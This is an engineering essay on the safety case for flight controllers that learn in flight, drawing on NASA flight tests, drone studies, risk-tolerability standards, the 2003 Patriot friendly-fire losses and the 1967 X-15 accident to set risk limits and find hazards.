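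By contrast, a slowly ageing industrial plant does not need a controller that keeps learning. Suppose deposits inside a heat exchanger add half a percentage point a month to the error in the controller's model, and the temperature might exceed its limit once the error passes 10%. Engineers then have 20 months to update the model. If a reviewed update takes three months, they can start it at any time in the first 17 months and still finish in time. Online learning would add risk without improving safety.

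If the deposits instead added five percentage points a month, the margin would last only two months, which is less time than an update takes. The operators could still reduce the plant's output or shut it down while they prepared the new version. Lost production might give them a commercial reason for online learning, but they should present it as a commercial reason.

Online learning helps only if the controller can learn enough, and act on it, before the margin runs out. Flight tests provide some evidence of how quickly and reliably controllers can do this.

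### NASA's neural networks on the F-15

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how NASA added online learning to a modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to work out how far to move each control surface, and a feedback loop corrected the remaining errors. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, then added their own corrections. Each multiplied its inputs by a set of weights and added up the results. The three networks had only 23 weights between them, and 80 times a second the system adjusted each one by this rule:

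change in weight = −gain × (error × input + damping × size of error × weight) × time step

The first term in the brackets changes the weight to reduce the error. The second pulls the weight back towards zero, which limits its growth. The engineers also capped the weights and set dead zones, ranges of error too small to trigger learning. They flew a simulated, undamaged aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres and set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they observed.

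In early 2006 the team simulated a jammed left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. A pitch command now had half its intended effect and also made the aircraft roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The networks generally improved the pitch response, but one pilot rated the roll handling 7 in two of three tests because the aircraft tended to oscillate in response to the pilot's corrections.

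Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight the system had learned, which fed roll commands into the pitch control. A change in a second weight would have compensated, but that weight did not change because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, a range in which errors are ignored to prevent too much learning.

The pilots were learning too. Without the networks, one pilot's ratings of the jammed aircraft on two parts of the task improved from 6 and 5 to 3 and 3 on a later day with the same failure. This makes it harder to tell how much the networks contributed. An uncrewed aircraft would also have no pilot to make up for the networks' mistakes.

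The networks did better when NASA made the aircraft less stable by altering the response of its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings. Bosworth measured the phase margin, the extra phase lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting tested both with and without the networks, they raised the margin from 17 degrees to 46. But the networks' weights kept changing with further manoeuvres, and one reached its limit when the pilot repeated a test. The learning rule adjusted the weights to reduce tracking errors and didn't use any measure of stability, so continued learning could improve tracking while reducing the stability margin.

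NASA then redesigned the networks. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) explains that one input in the earlier version came from the same error that drove the learning, so its weight tended to grow in one direction. Delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds could turn this growth into worsening oscillations. The team removed the input, simplified the dead zones, slowed the learning during large commands and made the weights decay over time.

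With the stabilator jammed, the average pilot rating for precise formation flying was 4 without the networks. It worsened to 5 with the first version and improved to 3 with the redesigned one. In a rolling manoeuvre, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without the networks to 7 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues caution that firm conclusions would need more pilot ratings. Still, online learning made the same aircraft worse or better depending on details that the designers understood only after flying it. NASA began a new project in 2009 to develop more intuitive adaptive controllers that engineers could verify thoroughly, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*.

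### Neural-Fly and its successors

Neural-Fly, a controller for drones in wind, divides the learning between the ground and the air. O'Connell and colleagues collected 12 minutes of flight data in six wind conditions and trained a network to find patterns in the aerodynamic force that hold in any wind. In flight, the network stays fixed and the controller adjusts only how much of each pattern to use:

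estimated wind force = fixed network's output × adjustable coefficients

The controller adjusts the coefficients using the drone's position error and the error in the predicted force. Because the coefficients enter the equation in this simple way, the team could prove that, under certain assumptions, the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound. Each update takes about three milliseconds on a computer the size of a credit card.

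The team compared it with three controllers that had no learned model, on a figure-of-eight course in a wind tunnel. One used ordinary feedback. The other two, L1 and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), estimated the disturbing force directly and cancelled it. The average position errors, in centimetres, were:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Ordinary feedback | L1 | INDI | Neural-Fly |
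|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including winds twice as strong as any in its training data. But in the strongest wind, it reduced the error of ordinary feedback by 12.9 centimetres and INDI reduced it by 11.5, so most of the benefit there was available without a learned model. The remaining 1.4 centimetres might matter for a drone flying through a narrow gate, but would matter much less for one crossing an open field.

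A later paper, *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation* (2026), uses a similar division between a trained model and online adjustment but changes the adaptation rule. In simulation, the tracking error was 15.8 centimetres with a classic rule, 8.3 with the new rule, and 7.4 with a version using least squares.

*Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) describes a drone that trains a candidate correction to its model and validates it on board before the controller can use it. With no wind, the adaptive and non-adaptive versions differed by only 1.9%, so learning did little when the original model was adequate. In a steady wind of five metres per second, the drone stayed under control while it trained, validated and installed updates, although it remained off its target position.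 An automatic check is weaker than a human review, but the drone can complete it during a flight.

### Learning from nothing on a business jet

Neural-Fly and the F-15 both began with substantial prior knowledge. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe tests of a controller that began each trial with no model of its aircraft, a Cessna Citation II. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the system moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded. It then learned to follow pitch or roll commands, one axis at a time.

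Five of the 21 trials failed, all among the first ten, in which the controller learned its model beforehand and did not update it during use. In two of the failures, the controller learned the effect of its commands with the wrong sign, which reversed its response. The last 11 trials used continuous learning and all succeeded, including three with the landing gear or flaps extended. The improvement is encouraging, but the team had also gained experience and adjusted its methods by then.

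Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that the tests did not include engine failure or turbulence. They also report that the Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace.

The example aircraft has only one second, so an initial learning period of 20 seconds would be far too long. At the F-15's rate, its controller could make 80 updates in that second, but they might provide little information, because the controller learns what a surface does only by moving it. Konatala and colleagues added small, regular movements to their commands for this reason. A damaged aircraft that is already rolling has little opportunity to make such test movements.

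The most plausible online learner for the example aircraft would therefore start from a tested model and adjust only a few bounded numbers, such as how strongly each control surface turns the aircraft. Its makers should compare it, on the same simulated damage, with L1 control, a prepared set of models and a frozen model with memory. If it saves aircraft that all three alternatives would lose, they have a case for learning in flight. Once the aircraft is flying steadily, the controller can stop learning and keep the model that worked, unless the aircraft's behaviour changes again.

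## Setting a risk limit when no person can step in

Even if the makers of the example aircraft show that learning in flight saves aircraft that every simpler controller would lose, they still have to show that the aircraft is safe enough to fly over people. For that they need a limit on the risk. Because nobody can do the controller's task, they have no record of human performance to base the limit on and no person who can correct the controller's mistakes.

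### The human yardstick and the human backup

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. A UN official quoted in AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to take effect in January 2027. The rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This standard is easy to explain, and road accidents produce new statistics every year, but it still needs interpretation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, points out that general accident data do not show how competent and careful drivers perform. The data include drunk and distracted drivers, so a system could match the average and still drive worse than a careful person.

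There are no statistics on how often pilots stop a damaged aircraft's roll within a second. Researchers could test pilots in a simulator and record that they fail every time, but a standard based on that result would not limit the risk, because even a controller that succeeded once in a hundred attempts would meet it.

If a capable person catches nine out of ten of a machine's errors, the machine can make ten times as many errors as it could alone and still have the same accident rate. Without that person, the machine and its other safeguards have to provide that tenfold reduction themselves. A system that no person can correct therefore needs a better controller for the same level of risk, even though it is harder to say what that level should be.

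### What the other yardsticks assume

British law requires employers to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, takes the test for this from a 1949 court judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and must adopt a safety measure unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure even when the sacrifice outweighs the expected benefit, and the larger the risk, the larger the excess the employer must accept.

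This test assumes that people know which measures are available and roughly how much each one achieves. Inspectors usually rely on established good practice. Where a new technology has none, as with controllers that learn in flight, HSE expects firms to follow existing good practice as far as it applies and then to compare the remaining risk with the sacrifice of reducing it further. The test also sets no upper limit on risk by itself, so a very dangerous aircraft could pass if every improvement were ruinously expensive.

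Another way to set the limit is to require that a new system be no riskier than an existing one. European Union rules for driverless vehicles suggest a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. This comparison assumes that a similar service exists and that its own risk is tolerable. For the example aircraft, the result depends largely on which comparison is chosen. It would be easy to improve on the same aircraft without learning but far harder to match a crewed airliner, since the National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022.

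A regulator can instead fix a ceiling on the risk to any one person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, suggests these limits for the annual risk of death:

| Annual risk of death | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for nearly all workers |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who bear the risk in the wider interest of society |
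| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable for both groups |

Between the upper limit and one in a million, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The upper limit rests on the assumptions that every person has a right to some protection, whatever the benefits to others, and that somebody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. HSE treats the figures as guidelines, and most industries stay well below the upper limit. In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. A limit for individuals may not account for the danger of a single large accident, so a separate guideline for major industrial sites says that an accident killing 50 or more people should not be expected more than once in 5,000 years.

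These limits are old, but Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, still bases its decisions on the same idea of tolerable risk. The limits do not automatically apply to aircraft. In its earlier guidance on nuclear power, HSE noted that people may tolerate risks from some industries more readily than from others.

The last way to set the limit is to compare the risk with what happens if nobody does the task. HSE accepts that, to save lives, emergency services may need to take normally intolerable risks for a short time. This reasoning holds only if the harm of doing nothing is known and no third option exists.

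For the example aircraft, the case for a learning controller depends on when someone compares the options. Once the aircraft is damaged and rolling, doing nothing will probably lose it, so almost any learning controller looks worthwhile. But the owners decide before take-off whether to install one, and at that point they could still send the cargo by road. They therefore have to count all the hours of undamaged flight, when the controller has little to offer and might still go wrong.

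For a task that people cannot perform, the ceiling is the best starting point because it does not depend on a record of human performance. Comparing the system with a version that does not learn then shows whether learning helps at all. If the system passes both tests, its owners should still reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Arguments based on the harm of leaving the task undone should be reserved for rescues and similar emergencies, and a delivery company should not be able to use them to exceed the ceiling.

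### Safety integrity levels and risk credit

Once they have a limit for the whole system, engineers divide it among the parts. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4 and describe how dependable a safety function has to be. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of level 1 and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as an example of level 4. IEC 61508, the international standard behind the levels, attaches these ranges to them:

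| Level | Dangerous failures of a function in continuous use, per million hours | Chance that a function used only on demand fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Higher levels also require more redundancy, stricter design rules and more rigorous testing. A manufacturer can't claim level 4 just because a component has worked so far.

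Risk credit is the factor by which engineers may divide the calculated risk to account for a safeguard. If a parachute works nine times out of ten when an aircraft loses control, its credit is ten, so engineers divide the rate at which aircraft lose control by ten to get the crash rate. The credit applies only if the parachute can detect the loss of control and open before the aircraft hits the ground, does not depend on the equipment whose failure it protects against, and has been tested in realistic conditions.

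A safeguard can lose most of its credit if it shares equipment with the system it protects. Suppose a third of all losses of control come from a power failure that also disables the parachute. If the parachute fails one time in ten in the other cases, it fails in 40% of cases overall, and its credit drops from 10 to 2.5. Anyone who multiplies the credits of several safeguards assumes that they fail independently.

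Engineers can also count an operator's response as a safeguard when they calculate risk. In chemical plants, they often divide the calculated risk by ten for an operator who responds to an alarm, provided the alarm is clear, the operator has practised the response and there are at least several minutes to carry it out. If the operator cannot respond before the harm occurs, the calculated risk should stay the same.

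### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, although trained crews were supervising it. Patriot's computer did not learn and used fixed criteria to classify the objects its radar tracked, so the case is evidence only about supervision.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria were very broad, to cover missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about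 a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) puts the time for this decision at less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the time only in passing.

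The crew had enough time in a minute to decide not to press a button, but little chance of discovering that the computer was wrong. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They also lacked the codes for one of the systems that identify friendly aircraft. To earn risk credit, a supervisor needs enough time to get independent evidence, understand it and change the outcome, which takes much longer than pressing a button.

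Adding more people did not help in the other case. On 2 April, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military investigation found that their matching reports made them increasingly confident. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Each site's mistake made the others look right, so the three checks were not independent. If they had been, and each site had missed one error in ten, all three would have missed the same error only once in a thousand times.

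The Army already had evidence from a series of operational tests that the computer could misclassify aircraft. Hawley found that people had assumed operators could compensate for this weakness, but that nobody had tested the assumption. In effect, the system's developers gave the operators risk credit without evidence. US units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft.

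American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had followed the procedures. Years of focus on one kind of task had also weakened the skills of the people meant to be the backup. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

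The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving operators more control. It considered a largely automatic system suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. This recommendation is compatible with the view that the operators deserved no credit, because the board also called for new software, displays and training, which might let operators earn it.

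Even then, the credit could not be given without proof. Hawley reports that in a later test of revised Patriot software, friendly-fire losses and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. Better displays and training could at least give a Patriot crew a chance to use its minute well, but they could not give that chance to the remote pilot of the example aircraft, who has less than a second to work out how a damaged aircraft responds. The remote pilot therefore earns no credit for that part of the flight.

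### The example aircraft's figures

The figures for the example aircraft are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from its tests and flight records. Damage that affects control occurs 100 times per million flight hours. The aircraft then loses control with probability 0.5 without learning and 0.05 with it. When it loses control, it releases a parachute, which fails one time in ten, and every failure leads to a crash.

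The limit starts from harm to people on the ground, which must not happen more than 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, or once in ten million hours. If the aircraft crashes over a town, there is a 0.1 chance that it harms someone. The limit on crashes over a town is therefore:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one per million hours

Without learning, the crash rate is:

10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or five per million hours

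This is five times the limit. With learning, damage leads to only 0.5 crashes per million hours, which seems to solve the problem. But the learning controller may also cause losses of control in undamaged flight, for example by updating its model from a false sensor reading. If it does so *x* times per hour, the full crash rate is:

(10⁻⁴ × 0.05 + *x*) × 0.1

Learning reduces the risk only if this is less than 5 × 10⁻⁶, so *x* has to be below 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁶, *x* can be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives the same results per million flight hours:

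| Losses of control that learning causes in undamaged flight | Crashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Within the limit |
| 5 | 1 | Exactly at the limit |
| 20 | 2.5 | Safer than without learning, but above the limit |
| 45 | 5 | No safer than without learning |
| 95 | 10 | Twice as many crashes as without learning |

The yardsticks give different results for a controller with between 5 and 45 losses of control per million hours. Such a controller makes the aircraft safer than it was, so it passes a comparison with the existing system, but the aircraft is still too dangerous to fly over towns.

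The allowance of five per million hours falls within safety integrity level 1, which is much less strict than the level 4 that the National Academies suggest for electronic flight controls. It is this loose because the aircraft carries no people and has a parachute. Meeting it is still hard to prove from flight records alone, since 95% confidence would take about 600,000 hours without such a failure.

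Now suppose the manufacturer claims that a remote pilot would recover the aircraft nine times out of ten, and takes a risk credit of ten. The condition for meeting the limit becomes:

(10⁻⁴ × 0.05 + *x*) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁶

The allowance for *x* rises to 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 95 per million hours, which is 19 times the correct figure. Because the pilot can't act in time, an aircraft that used the full allowance would crash ten times per million hours. That is ten times the limit and twice the crash rate of the aircraft without learning.

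The same mistake could also hide the need for improvement. With a false credit of ten, the aircraft without learning would appear to crash only 0.5 times per million hours, within the limit. The owners might then fly it over towns unchanged, although its real crash rate was five times the limit.

The risk estimate may still include credit for the remote pilot guiding the aircraft away from houses once it is flying steadily, since this lowers the chance that a later crash harms someone. The manufacturer would have to test how often pilots succeed and apply the credit only to aircraft that reach steady flight.

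### The objection that the figures are too precise

Nobody knows such rates to two significant figures. Damage might occur 50 or 200 times per million hours, and past accident records cannot give the chance that a new kind of controller will fail in a way its designers did not imagine. HSE warns that numerical estimates used by themselves can mislead, for instance because the sample of accidents may be too small or include accidents that developed differently from the one in question. The Joint Research Centre adds that simply summing the remaining risks of rare driving situations can lead to wrong conclusions. Some safety engineers also criticize the targets themselves, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

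The choice of what to count can matter even more than precision. Patriot's two friendly-fire losses were 18% of US engagements, but only about one in 20,000 friendly flights. Both figures are correct, but the first suggests that an order to fire needed far more checking, while the second could make the system look very safe.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone, but the calculation still shows which assumptions the decision depends on. If the example aircraft's parachute fails one time in five instead of one in ten, damage alone causes one crash per million hours even with learning. The allowance for errors in undamaged flight then falls from five to zero. The same happens if damage is twice as common as expected, or if the learning controller loses one damaged aircraft in ten instead of one in twenty.

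A factor-of-two error in any of these three figures would therefore use up the whole allowance. A reviewer who knows this can ask for more tests of the parachute, especially in a fast roll, and insist on a margin below the limit. Without the calculation, the manufacturer could call the parachute "reliable" and nobody would know whether it was reliable enough. Similarly, the calculation requires somebody to express the reassuring statement that "a pilot monitors every flight" as a factor of ten and defend that figure.

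This defence fails if the manufacturer picks its assumptions to produce the answer it wants. Reviewers should see the evidence for the figures that matter most and try less favourable values themselves. Where there is no good evidence, HSE suggests working from a credible bad scenario. For the example aircraft, a reviewer could assume that learning causes 100 losses of control per million hours in undamaged flight. The crash rate would then be 10.5 per million hours, and the aircraft could meet the harm limit only on routes where a crash had less than about a 1% chance of harming someone. The reviewer could restrict the aircraft to those routes until better evidence was available.

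### Who bears the risk and who gains

A limit per flight hour does not show how the risk is shared. Suppose a fleet of example aircraft flies a million hours a year and just meets the harm limit, so it harms one person every ten years on average. If a million people live under its routes and share the risk equally, each has a one in ten million chance of harm in a year. Even if every harm were a death, this would be well below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

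But cargo aircraft converge on depots. If nearly all of the risk fell on 1,000 people living beside a depot, each would face a risk of about one in 10,000 a year. That would reach the ceiling for members of the public, even though the fleet's harm rate per hour had not changed. The owners therefore need to check the risk to the most exposed people as well as the average risk.

These people may also gain the least. Owners save money and customers get their goods, while a family near the depot may get only noise and risk. Safety rules often protect such people more strictly than workers, who have training and are paid for the job. HSE's ceiling for the public is a tenth of its ceiling for workers. Ministry of Defence guidance (2013) allows a military project to set one limit for trained personnel, a stricter one for employees only indirectly involved, and the strictest for independent third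 parties such as the public.

The Patriot system also protected troops on the ground while exposing the aircrews flying overhead to the risk of a mistaken launch. The Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success, since none of the ballistic missiles that attacked the coalition's forces caused any damage or deaths.

The example aircraft's owners could reduce the risk without a learning controller by flying over open country. A crash there might have only a 1% chance of harming someone, so the aircraft would cause harm 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is half the limit. The detour would take more fuel and time. A learning controller would let the owners keep the shorter route, but people in the town would then bear a risk that the detour could have avoided. Before flying over the town, the owners should have to show that the extra fuel and time are grossly disproportionate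 to that risk. Their case would be stronger if the cargo were blood for the town's hospital than if it were parcels for somewhere else.

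## Finding the hazards that learning adds

Learning must not cause the example aircraft to lose control more than five times per million hours of undamaged flight. That limit covers every way learning could go wrong, including ways the makers have overlooked, so they need to search for hazards systematically.

According to the National Academies, engineers usually identify hazards and their causes, estimate how likely and severe each one is, choose safeguards, and then write safety requirements for the hardware and software. Many start with failure mode and effects analysis, which traces the consequences of each component's failure in turn. This works well for parts that break, but when the networks on NASA's F-15 made the aircraft oscillate, they were following their learning rule exactly, and the rule's settings caused the problem.

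### From losses to requirements

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead of components. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. The analysis has five steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
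2. Draw the control structure: every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives.
3. List the unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to give a command that the system needs, give one that does harm, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late.
4. Trace the causes of each unsafe action.
5. Write a requirement that rules it out.

STPA assumes that every controller acts on a model of the process it controls, such as a pilot's mental picture of the aircraft, and that many accidents happen when the model no longer matches the process. In the example aircraft, the model is a set of numbers for how strongly each control surface turns the aircraft, and learning changes these numbers in flight. Analysts should therefore treat the learning component as a separate controller, whose actions are to start updating the model, update it and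 stop updating it.

For the example aircraft, the losses are an injury on the ground and the destruction of the aircraft. The hazard is an aircraft in flight that no longer follows its commands. In the drawing, the learning component changes the flight controller's model, the flight controller moves the control surfaces, and the sensors send the resulting motion to both the learning component and the flight controller. The remote pilot and the manufacturer are drawn above them. The pilot can switch learning off in steady flight, and the manufacturer sets the thresholds and issues new software.

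| Unsafe control action | How it leads to a crash | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning starts without damage | A worse model replaces a good one | Turbulence briefly spoils the model's predictions | Learning causes at most five losses of control per million hours of undamaged flight |
| Learning starts too late | The roll becomes impossible to recover | The trigger averages sensor readings over too long a period | A useful correction begins within one second of the damage |
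| Learning uses a faulty sensor's readings | The model fits a motion that never happened | One sensor sends false values that resemble damage | The model changes only if an independent sensor supports the reading |
| Learning does not stop | The model drifts away from one that worked | Turbulence keeps the prediction error above the stopping threshold | Learning stops once flight is steady and restarts only if the aircraft's behaviour changes again |

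The problem in each row usually has several causes. Learning might also fail to stop because the remote pilot's command never arrives, or because nobody defined "steady flight". Each cause may need its own, more detailed requirement.

Starting to learn within a second makes false starts harder to avoid, because a sensitive trigger also reacts to turbulence. If the aircraft checks for damage 80 times a second, the rate at which the F-15's networks learned, it makes 288 billion checks in a million flight hours. If one check in a billion triggers learning by mistake, there are 288 false starts, almost three times the number of real cases of damage. No more than five of them, or 1.7%, can be allowed to end in a loss of control. So besides building a good trigger, the makers have to make nearly all false starts harmless.

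STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot replace calculating the crash rate. It also depends on analysts who know which hazards to look for, and a controller that keeps changing has several that fixed software does not.

### Unstable updates and uninformative data

Adaptation becomes unstable when the step size is too large, as in the earlier example of a model with one parameter. The parameter then swings back and forth, and the control surfaces swing with it until they move as fast as their actuators allow.

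Delay makes this much more likely. In that example, learning settles for any step size below 2 if each update uses the latest error. If the error is four updates old (50 milliseconds at 80 updates a second), the limit falls to about 0.35. A step size of 0.5, which worked well without the delay, then produces growing oscillations. A team that tests its learning rule in a simulator without realistic delays could easily miss these oscillations.

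Even plentiful data can also be too uniform to determine a model's parameters. Suppose an aircraft has two elevators that always move together, and each contributes 1.0 to its pitching acceleration. The data show only the total of 2.0, so a model that credits 1.6 to the left elevator and 0.4 to the right still predicts every motion perfectly. If the right elevator then jams, the controller will rely on an estimate of the left one's effect that is 60% too high. The warning sign is a parameter that drifts while the prediction error stays small. The wrong parameters do no harm until the aircraft does something unusual, and then the harm is sudden.

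### Forgetting, bad objectives and self-selected data

*Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pereira and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that was trained on balanced data but now drives only in the dark. As it keeps learning, it may get better at driving at night and worse at driving by day.

The average error rate can hide forgetting. Suppose 99% of recent driving was at night. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% at night but rises from 2% to 20% by day, the overall rate still improves, from 2% to about 1.2%. Only a separate test of daytime driving would show the loss. The example aircraft can largely avoid forgetting if it learns only after damage and reloads its tested model before the next flight.

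A badly specified objective is dangerous in any learned controller. Pereira and Thomas explain that an objective covering only the task gives no weight to anything else, including changes that might hurt someone. If the example aircraft's controller learns only to reduce tracking error, it may move the control surfaces hard enough to tear a cracked tail. Testers have a chance to find this flaw in a frozen model because it stays the same. An online learner can move further in the wrong direction after testing ends, improving its score while something the score doesn't measure gets worse.

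A controller's actions also determine the data it collects. Suppose the example aircraft's early left turns go badly, and its controller begins to favour right turns. It then gathers little data on left turns, so its model of them stays poor and it keeps avoiding them. Its average error falls because it makes fewer of the turns it does badly. Engineers can detect this by checking whether the range of recorded manoeuvres is narrowing. An attacker who corrupts the data can produce many of the same effects.

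### One bad update across a fleet

If every aircraft learns separately, a bad update endangers only that aircraft. Sharing updates lets the whole fleet benefit from one aircraft's experience, but it also spreads mistakes. Ordinary software has the same problem. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers before CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later.

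Suppose a shared update makes the example aircraft lose control once every 10,000 hours. An aircraft that flies ten hours a day would go nearly three years, on average, before losing control. A fleet of 500 would average one loss of control every two days. The fault would be found much sooner in the fleet than in a single aircraft, but by then every aircraft would have it.

Faults that depend on the weather are worse. If the update fails only in icing, one cold front could trigger the fault in every aircraft in a region within hours, before anyone had compared the first two reports. A risk calculation that assumes the aircraft fail independently would underestimate this risk.

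### The X-15 accident of 15 November 1967

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of an X-15 rocket aircraft as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Major Michael Adams was flying to about 250,000 feet, where the air is so thin that the tail surfaces have little effect and small thrusters have to turn the aircraft.

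The adaptive system, the MH-96, adjusted a separate gain for each of pitch, roll and yaw. The gain set how far the control surfaces moved to correct an error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. The surfaces had less effect in thinner air, so the gain had to be higher. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system found the right gain without measuring the air, by raising it until the control loop began to oscillate slightly and lowering it when the oscillation passed a preset size. The aircraft made 65 flights with this system, and NASA considered it better than the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

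But the oscillation was an unreliable signal. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contained some of the same frequencies, which usually pushed the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose too high. The system had only three adjustable numbers, but uninformative data was still a hazard. During development, the gains drifted too high when there was little motion to measure, and the controls shook when the aircraft moved again.

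Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. The electrical noise repeatedly drove the adaptive gains down, according to Thompson and Welsh, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. Adams rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right.

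Just after the top of the climb, Adams switched to direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick. The attitude indicator had two modes, and the evidence suggests that Adams mistook one for the other. He did not correct the drift and forgot to disengage the adaptive system. Just under three minutes after the arcing began, the aircraft was in a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, reaching that limit in one axis took away control of the other. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

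Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system. But they find that he had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance, very likely could not recognise the control problems and had an extremely high workload. The later review found no evidence that spatial disorientation, which the original investigators suspected, had affected the climb or the experiments.

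People on the ground had better evidence than Adams did. The data sent from the aircraft had become erratic, one controller saw that it didn't match the radar, and another reported a control problem. Yet in the three minutes before the spin, ground control told Adams at least seven times that the flight was on course or looking good. According to the review, the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it.

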